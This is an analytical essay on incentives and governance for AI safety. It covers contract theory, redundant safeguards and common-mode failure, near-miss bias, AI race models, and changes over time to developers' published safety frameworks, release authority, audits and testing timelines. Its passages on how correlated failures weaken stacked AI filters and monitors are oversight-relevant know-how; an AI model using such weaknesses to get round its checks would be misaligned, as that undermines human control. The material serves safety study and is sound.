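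Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is home remodeling. Delays are common and very disruptive, yet homeowners rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can check the date but has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a contractor with a deadline bonus would neglect all of these. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job done without any such care is worth nothing to the homeowner, a flat fee is the best contract, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. They assume that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the homeowner asks. Deadline clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

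The same reasoning applies to a team at an AI developer that divides ten units of effort between release progress and safety evidence. Suppose its reward from each task grows with the square root of the effort, so each added unit earns less than the one before. If *r* and *s* are the units spent on release and safety, and *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two rewards, the team maximizes *a*√*r* + *b*√*s* by choosing *r*/*s* = (*a*/*b*)². Suppose also that the company needs both tasks, so the work is worth *r* × *s* to it.

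| Reward for release compared with safety | Units on release | Units on safety | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Twice as strong | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Three times as strong | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Tripling the release reward reduces the value of the team's work to the company by almost two thirds, even though everyone on the team works as hard as before and still cares about safety. Managers could restore the even split by tripling the safety reward too, but they would need some countable measure of safety work. If they count completed tests, the team can run many easy ones.

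Managers can also weaken the release reward or constrain the team's choices. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for bonuses when performance is hard to assess. If the team may not release anything until it has spent four units on safety evidence, it splits its effort six and four, worth 24, even under the strongest release reward in the table. But the reviewer who enforces the rule then faces the measurement problem, because they must be able to tell four units of evidence from one unit and a long document.

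Another of their proposals is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer stronger bonuses in the first. For an AI developer, that could mean a safety group with small bonuses or none, separate from the people whose bonuses depend on the launch. This separation works only as far as the tasks are separable. If the safety group has to ask the launch group for computing time or model access, the launch bonus still affects how much testing gets done.

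The formal model assumes that the employer wants the right balance and lacks only information. A real developer may not want it, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders, while the revenue from an early release goes to the company. Investors also see a new AI model long before they learn whether it was tested thoroughly, so staff who own shares are in effect paid a bonus for releasing it, which managers cannot remove. The formal model includes professional pride and fear of disgrace only as part of the work people do willingly, though these motives can be strong among people who joined a company because they worry about AI.

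### The arithmetic of redundancy

Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that each task should be one person's responsibility. High-reliability theorists instead recommend overlapping people and equipment, and their usual argument is that independent safeguards rarely all fail together. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, independently of one another, the probability that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. Sandia relied on the same multiplication for its pair of strong links.

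Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. That cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or five times in 10,000. The remaining failures are still independent and all three coincide with probability 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million, so the shared cause accounts for almost all of the probability that all three safeguards fail.

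| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5 percent of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 5.01 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 5.00 in 10,000 |

A small overlap makes the three safeguards about 500 times less dependable than in the simple calculation, and adding a fourth barely helps. Reducing the shared fraction from 5 to 2.5 percent would halve the risk. A developer that already has three filters built on the same model would therefore probably gain more from replacing one with a different kind of check than from adding a fourth. To measure the overlap, it would have to run all the filters on the same attacks and count how often they fail together, because testing each one separately would not show this.

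### When added safeguards backfire

Unlike filters and switches, people can know that they have backups. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials rushed to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned of three ways this could make the sites less secure.

Adding backups can make a system less safe in three ways. The first is common-mode failure, which Sagan illustrates with aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines will fail, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Likewise, an extra guard may be working for the attackers. The second is shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to act. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel well protected take on more dangerous work. The bomber over Thule is an example of the first, since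 the backup could itself have caused the disaster.

Sagan illustrated shirking with invented numbers. A lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal, shows how much this result depends on the assumed reduction. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the force's effectiveness never falls to zero. If the reduction is 5 percent, adding guards keeps improving protection until it is almost complete. The table gives the chance of stopping an attack under each assumption, if one effective guard is enough to stop it.

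| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Each loses 15 percent (Bunn) | Each loses 5 percent (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers Sagan's version less plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run those sites evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the other five worthless. Extra guards may also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants told a watchdog group that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight, and it would have enough people to apply a two-person rule. A single traitor also matters less among 20 guards than among five.

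Bunn found support for part of Sagan's warning. Interviews at some commercial plants suggested that hurried expansion of guard forces after 2001 had led to exhausted guards, weaker background checks and shorter training. But there was no public data on how strong these effects were. Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold. These exercises would probably miss shirking, the effect that most needs measuring, because guards are unlikely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

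Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. In the set-up, described in a 2007 conference version, a site needs ten guards but has eight. Managers notice the gap after a delay and hire until security seems adequate or the budget runs out. With all three mechanisms switched off, security recovers to the desired level and stays there.

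Common-mode failure, in the form of infiltrators, made the policy backfire. Managers could supervise only a limited number of guards, so more infiltrators got in as the force grew. Security rose at first but fell before it reached the target, and managers responded by hiring still more guards. With shirking alone, the site reached its target but used many more guards than it should have needed. When combined with infiltration, shirking made the decline in security worse. Ghaffarzadegan counts these results as support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though the result for shirking alone is evidence of waste rather than of a loss of security.

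Overcompensation alone did not reduce security. It even softened the effect of infiltration for a while, because managers cut back dangerous work when they saw security decline. Over a longer period, though, managers kept adding dangerous work until the site had no margin left, whether the attackers were weak or strong at the start. An AI developer could do the same if it used each improvement in its safeguards to justify releasing a more capable model. Its measured risk would stay level for years while the harm from a single failure grew.

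The simulation cannot show how likely extra guards are to reduce security. In Ghaffarzadegan's equations, the chance that a guard is an infiltrator rises tenfold when the force goes from 10 percent to 20 percent beyond what managers can supervise, but that increase is not based on data. If the chance rose more slowly, adding guards might never reduce security. In the simulation, security recovered when managers expanded supervision along with the guard force, a result that is more convincing because it depends less on the exact numbers. For a developer, the equivalent of supervision is time to check whether its monitors work, which it can easily forget to set aside when it adds them.

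### How people judge a lucky escape

Overcompensation starts when people feel safe, and near misses can also make them feel safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure only by luck.

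Participants rated the manager who escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. According to a summary in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought the lucky manager deserved promotion more than the one who failed, although the two had made the same choices. NASA staff and students both judged this way, so technical experience was not enough to prevent it. An organization that promotes people this way will gradually fill its senior ranks with people who took risks and were lucky.

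Other experiments tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one, students ran a simulated mission day by day, with payoffs that depended on their performance, and could look up estimates of damage to the vehicle's wheels. Two groups received the same failure data, but one also read a paragraph describing a near miss. People with near-miss information felt the situation was less dangerous and chose the riskier option more often.

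This could have been reasonable, since surviving a danger is some evidence, though usually weak, that it is smaller than it looked. Suppose an engineer thinks a part's failure rate is equally likely to be 5 or 20 percent, an average of 12.5 percent. After one safe flight, the average should fall only to about 11.9 percent. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had updated their estimates in this way and concluded that this did not account for their results. Participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

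At a company, a written risk estimate may therefore stay the same while the people who read it grow less worried. Deciding in advance what level of estimated risk will stop a release might help, because the decision would then depend less on how people feel at the time. Requiring staff to update the estimate would not help, since the estimate is not what changed.

How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later studied choices about hurricanes and oil drilling, and Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people underestimate danger when they see near misses as "disasters that did not occur". AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, explains that the researchers call these near misses "resilient" and contrast them with "vulnerable" ones,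 in which people notice how close the disaster came and are more willing to take precautions. An AI developer could report the same event as "the safeguard held" or "one of three safeguards held", and the two reports could lead managers to opposite conclusions.

Peter Madsen and colleagues examined records of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Design World reports that NASA was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. This is some evidence for high-reliability theory, which predicts that leaders' priorities affect learning. But leaders also talk more about safety after a disaster, and NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven during this period. Engineers may have examined anomalies more closely because of those deaths, regardless of what their leaders said.

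The experiments leave out much of how a company handles a near miss. Participants received a clear description of the event and had no career at stake or colleague to protect. Staff at a developer first have to notice that something almost went wrong, then decide whether to report it. The bias that Dillon and Tinsley found would add to the kind of concealment found in the nuclear records.

### Race models

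*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to be the first to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model.

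How safe the leading team can be without losing depends on its lead. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The trailing team will drop all its precautions if that gives it a chance to win. The leader therefore cannot choose a safety level above 0.3 without losing, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If each team would instead benefit half as much from a rival's safe victory as from its own, the trailing team has less reason to gamble. The leader can then choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

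More teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and complete hostility, the top team's average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less about one another's capabilities, because a team that does not know how small its lead is cannot tell how much safety it would have to give up to stay ahead.

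These results depend on a single race with one winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Real developers release a new model every few months, and a developer that comes second can still earn billions. Some safety work also helps a product sell. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual assumption that racing is each side's best move whatever the other does, arguing that people overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

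More recent models allow the race to continue over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues on secrecy because they model a single race, where the leader uses information about rivals only to decide how much caution to abandon. When the race continues, firms can also use that information to check whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain.

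Gan's own model follows three companies through a "takeoff" period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. If the companies race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that sets the same pace for all three, they take 69 months, and the chance is 4.1 percent.

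The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of competition in the model until the companies chose the assumed speed, then used the model to estimate why they go so fast. At that speed, a month's delay would reduce the accumulated risk by 8.3 percentage points on Gan's scale. Impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger would justify giving up only 0.75 points of that reduction, so the contest for first place has to account for the rest.

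The contest matters in every version of Gan's model, but the share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to it varies with the assumptions, and no estimate of that share deserves much confidence. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The average over both orders of removal is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes companies choose the assumed speed.

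Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Even if every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the baseline, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow down less than it did.

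*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The game resembles the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where cutting corners makes a developer faster but exposes it to a setback. The study analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units but could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

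Under these pay-offs, caution can leave a player worse off when a rival takes risks. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 units, and two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 7. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would expect only about 5, slightly less than by choosing Unsafe too.

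The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The rival's last move did. When two players were level, one who had just played Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe.

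The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence that players respond to a rival's behavior. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and narrowly. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed. The response to a rival's behavior suggests that a company's safety record could worsen because of something that happened at another company.

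The game leaves out some of the main reasons to worry about a race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied, whereas an AI accident could harm people with no stake in the contest. Players also faced no regulators, customers or employees.

In all of these models, a company is a single player that chooses and knows its own safety level. In real companies, leaders set a policy, and staff with deadlines and bonuses carry it out. If the chief executive in Armstrong and colleagues' race model chooses a safety level of 0.6 but the release team's rewards lower it to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent, though nobody decided to take the extra risk.

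## What developers' published safety rules show

A company's safety framework describes the level of safety its leaders intend. They revise it often, sometimes several times a year, and date each version. Readers can compare versions to see which commitments the company dropped or added, and check what else was happening at the time.

Loosening a safety rule does not always weaken it. Anthropic's first framework called for a full round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the old schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough testing. Some of the tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. A rushed test can make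 a dangerous model look harmless, so the extra time was partly a correction. But it also let models go twice as long between full checks, and the company made the change just after missing the old deadline.

A revision corrects a rule if the new version protects against the same danger at least as well, and weakens it if the new version allows the company to do something risky that the old one forbade. Many revisions do both.

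### Revisions close to a deadline

In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Shortly before, it had loosened two related rules. One had required it to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, by the time it built models that needed ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that promise in March, two months before it would have come due, because capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

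Under the other change, made on 14 May, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat requires many people to have an unguarded model, and that a trick to defeat the model's filters is more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. This reasoning is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could put the model online for everyone. The new rule was weaker because it allowed a gap in security that the old one did not.

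OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025, a day before it released its o3 model. The Decoder noted recent reports of shorter safety reviews at the company. The first version, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", listed persuasion among the dangers to track. The highest risk level for persuasion was a model persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a harmful belief. OpenAI removed the category in the second version because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" in a framework about severe harm. Mowshowitz quoted the old threshold in response in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. It is hard to see why a model that could persuade almost anyone would not count as a severe danger.

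A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework requires safeguards for dangerous models but sets no minimum level of assurance. A company can satisfy such a rule with a safeguard that often fails.

Developers do not always weaken their safety rules when a rival advances. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the latest version raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups. This change came in April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic had relaxed its own rules on insiders and in the same month that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over the model's ability to find software flaws.

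| Revision | Old rule | New rule | Company's reason | What was near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define ASL-4 tests by the time it builds models that need ASL-3 | Reconsider all thresholds when it upgrades safeguards | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | First use of ASL-3, two months later |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Track persuasion as a severe risk | Leave persuasion out | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | Release of o3, the next day |
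| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect models from most insiders | Exclude sophisticated insiders | Theft by staff adds little to the risk | First use of ASL-3, the same month |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Promise to delay only in certain situations involving rivals | One company's pause could leave the world less safe | Models close to a research threshold |
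| Anthropic, July 2026 | Share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff | Share them with at least 200 employees | Some details are too sensitive for a growing company | None apparent |

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic later described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the commitment was a constraint, so staff could not sacrifice safety work to launch earlier.

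On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It sets out its own plans in a separate roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

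Anthropic's old promise was less absolute than the company now suggests. The 2024 text allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Version 3.0, which turned that exception into the normal case, describes the old promise as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

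Anthropic's main defense is that if one careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests rarely give clear results. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Evidence like this is unlikely to persuade a government or a rival to stop.

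Some of the safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. The research organization RAND describes its highest standard of security for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this because it "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. To its credit, it instead changed the rule in public and gave its reasons, whereas NASA's engineers kept a rule in place while gradually stretching what it allowed.

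The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic feared having to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, but it conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". It had also met the ASL-3 requirements "at reasonable costs". Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had caused the company serious harm, and said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

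Semafor quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexibility to tying the company "to the mast". But Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to want to be released later. Likewise, a promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close, because a company with a comfortable lead has much less reason to break it.

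Anthropic could have kept a pause as the default and allowed itself to continue only after publishing evidence that rivals had made a pause pointless. That would have addressed its argument about the industry while still requiring it to justify continuing. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy did not cover. It had always been free to do that, so the addition does not replace the obligation to pause.

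The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a statement against Anthropic and issued it on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's public offering. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. The signatories include Dietterich, who had applied high-reliability theory to AI, and a few people with commercial interests in the field, among them a co-founder of xAI, now part of SpaceX.

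The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct about pausing. "Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic explained the rewrite in a long post on the day it took effect, though the word "pause" did not appear in it. The revision alone is not enough evidence for the conclusion, since a company can be more careful than its rules require. The organizers singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", so they were objecting to the gap between its image and its conduct rather than claiming that its rules were the worst.

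### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI adopted a clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI writes. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

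The public announcement is a useful safeguard, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. The test of overall risk is weaker, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, one more may add little to the total risk. Other companies could then make the same argument, and each might be right about its own small contribution while the total risk kept growing.

Anthropic's clauses instead specify when it must be careful. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it also promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good.

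Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are about to build highly capable models, and two of the rivals have excellent safeguards while the third has poor ones. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic does not have to delay even to match the two careful companies. Under a further clause, it will make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard, without having to delay, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. Delays are therefore required only in two fairly extreme cases, and the mixed case between them is the most likely. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

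The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model predicts much the same behavior, with the leader taking only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. Other developers did copy Anthropic's first framework, but companies can also copy exceptions, and by early 2026 several frameworks had them. In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a capability that rivals already offered might not count.

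### A threshold reached

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, at the point where a model could fit two years of progress at the past rate into one year. The company has since redefined the threshold more than once. The July 2026 version gives an example in which developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that pace would bring an 81-fold gain, which the threshold requires in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the threshold, because progress also depends on computing power and other things.

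The July revision narrowed the threshold by excluding cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level. But it also counted acceleration that the company expects and has not yet observed. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a report published a day earlier had found that Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. February's wording referred to what a model could do, so the revised definition probably brought the date forward. Anthropic had already weakened what it promised to do at the threshold, but the July revision made it more willing to say that it had reached it.

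The policy required a pause at that point only if one of the clauses about rivals applied, but Anthropic slowed down anyway. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that on 30 November Amodei put the delay in pre-training the company's next model at six weeks or more. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported a pause in general releases of new advanced models.

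Amodei also announced a new rule for internal deployment, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. In Perrow's terms, the wait loosens the coupling between one model and the next, because staff have two weeks to find a fault before the model can affect its successor. Two weeks is short for a fault that takes months to appear. Amodei presented the rule in an essay and described it as experimental, and the policy that would make such limits more formal is still to come. In its October roadmap, Anthropic planned a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*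 (2026).

The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic reported reaching its threshold, 12 days after the Center for AI Safety's statement and 11 days after the public offering. The dates alone do not establish which of these mattered most. The delay weakens the argument the company made in February, because it showed that Anthropic could slow down alone for at least six weeks. Amodei called such a delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still thinks stopping altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

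Anthropic has exceeded its written goals in smaller ways too. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could match all the outside participants in its reward program combined at finding ways around its weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. However, the company judged its own success and had written the goal to be achievable. It has also fallen short of its rules, as in 2024, when it ran tests after they were due.

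### Who can stop a release

Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft a report on the risks of its models, and separate reviewers criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on the assessment and any release plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally elects most of the board, are told of the decision afterward.

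This resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. On paper, the officer can stop a release by withholding approval. But the two-person rule works only if each person is free to refuse. The officer works for the company the chief executive runs, and the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and can receive complaints that someone has broken it. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it.

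The board and the trust do have to approve a decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. This is a sensible exception, since a company under competitive pressure will find that argument especially tempting. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It has only a consulting role when the board changes the policy itself.

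Version 3.0 also relied on Anthropic employees with access to the full risk reports to object if the public version left out too much. The July revision reduced the number of employees who must have that access. Limiting access makes leaks of dangerous details less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a misleading omission.

OpenAI gives its safety staff less formal power. Under its April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group has no veto, so it can delay a release only by persuading others. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in 2026. According to the outside analysis of version 3.1, that section is "thin" and the framework depends on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

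### Laws, audits and the White House Accord

Rules in California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California's law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and explain any material change. A large developer that broke its own framework would therefore be violating that law.

However, both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to satisfy these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal requirements, while the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Separate documents are a practical way to deal with several governments that use different definitions, but they may also leave the more ambitious promises in the document that is easier to change.

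The federal government has relied on the voluntary promises in the White House Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will thus choose their auditors up to a month before the standards for the auditors to check against are settled. Starting early has some value, but a company might choose an auditor whose methods suit it and then press for standards that match those methods.

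The case for independent audits begins with the fact that the people who write and interpret a company's rules also decide on releases and have a stake in the outcome. An outsider could confirm that a developer had carried out its promised tests and that the results supported the release, the kind of check that Stevens found missing for nuclear safety parts. Amodei now wants Congress to require testing and auditing, along with evaluators who work inside companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that legal liability for harm is not enough on its own.

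Auditors who depend on AI companies for their income have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy deals with this better than most, barring outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company and warning against those whose revenue depends entirely on it and similar companies. Reviewers get an almost complete risk report and may publish their criticisms. But the policy requires such a review only when the report both covers highly capable models and omits much from its public version. Anthropic also admits that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for this work.

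The outside reviews come too late to stop most releases. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, not with each model, and asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving it. A model released just after one report could be in use for half a year before outsiders reviewed the next report. Embedded evaluators could raise problems much earlier, but a company would still have to give the power to delay a launch to them or to someone who listens to them.

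Auditors would also need to check more than whether a company followed its current policy. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers could find that the company fully complied with version 3.4 of its policy even if it had released a model that the 2023 version would have required it to hold back.

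## What insiders report about testing time and dissent

Even with audits, outsiders learn mostly from current and former staff whether safety testers had enough time and whether anyone felt free to object to the results. Unlike the people who wrote the nuclear files, these staff are describing recent events, often anonymously, and many own shares in the company they describe.

### From six months to a few days

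OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. In July 2024 the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed people familiar with the launch of GPT-4o, reported that OpenAI's safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May release date that executives had already set. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

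The company's own system card describes a much longer effort. Red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, according to the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Both accounts can be true, because the red teaming and the tests for catastrophic risk were separate exercises. But GPT-4o launched on 13 May, so some of the red teaming took place after the public had the model.

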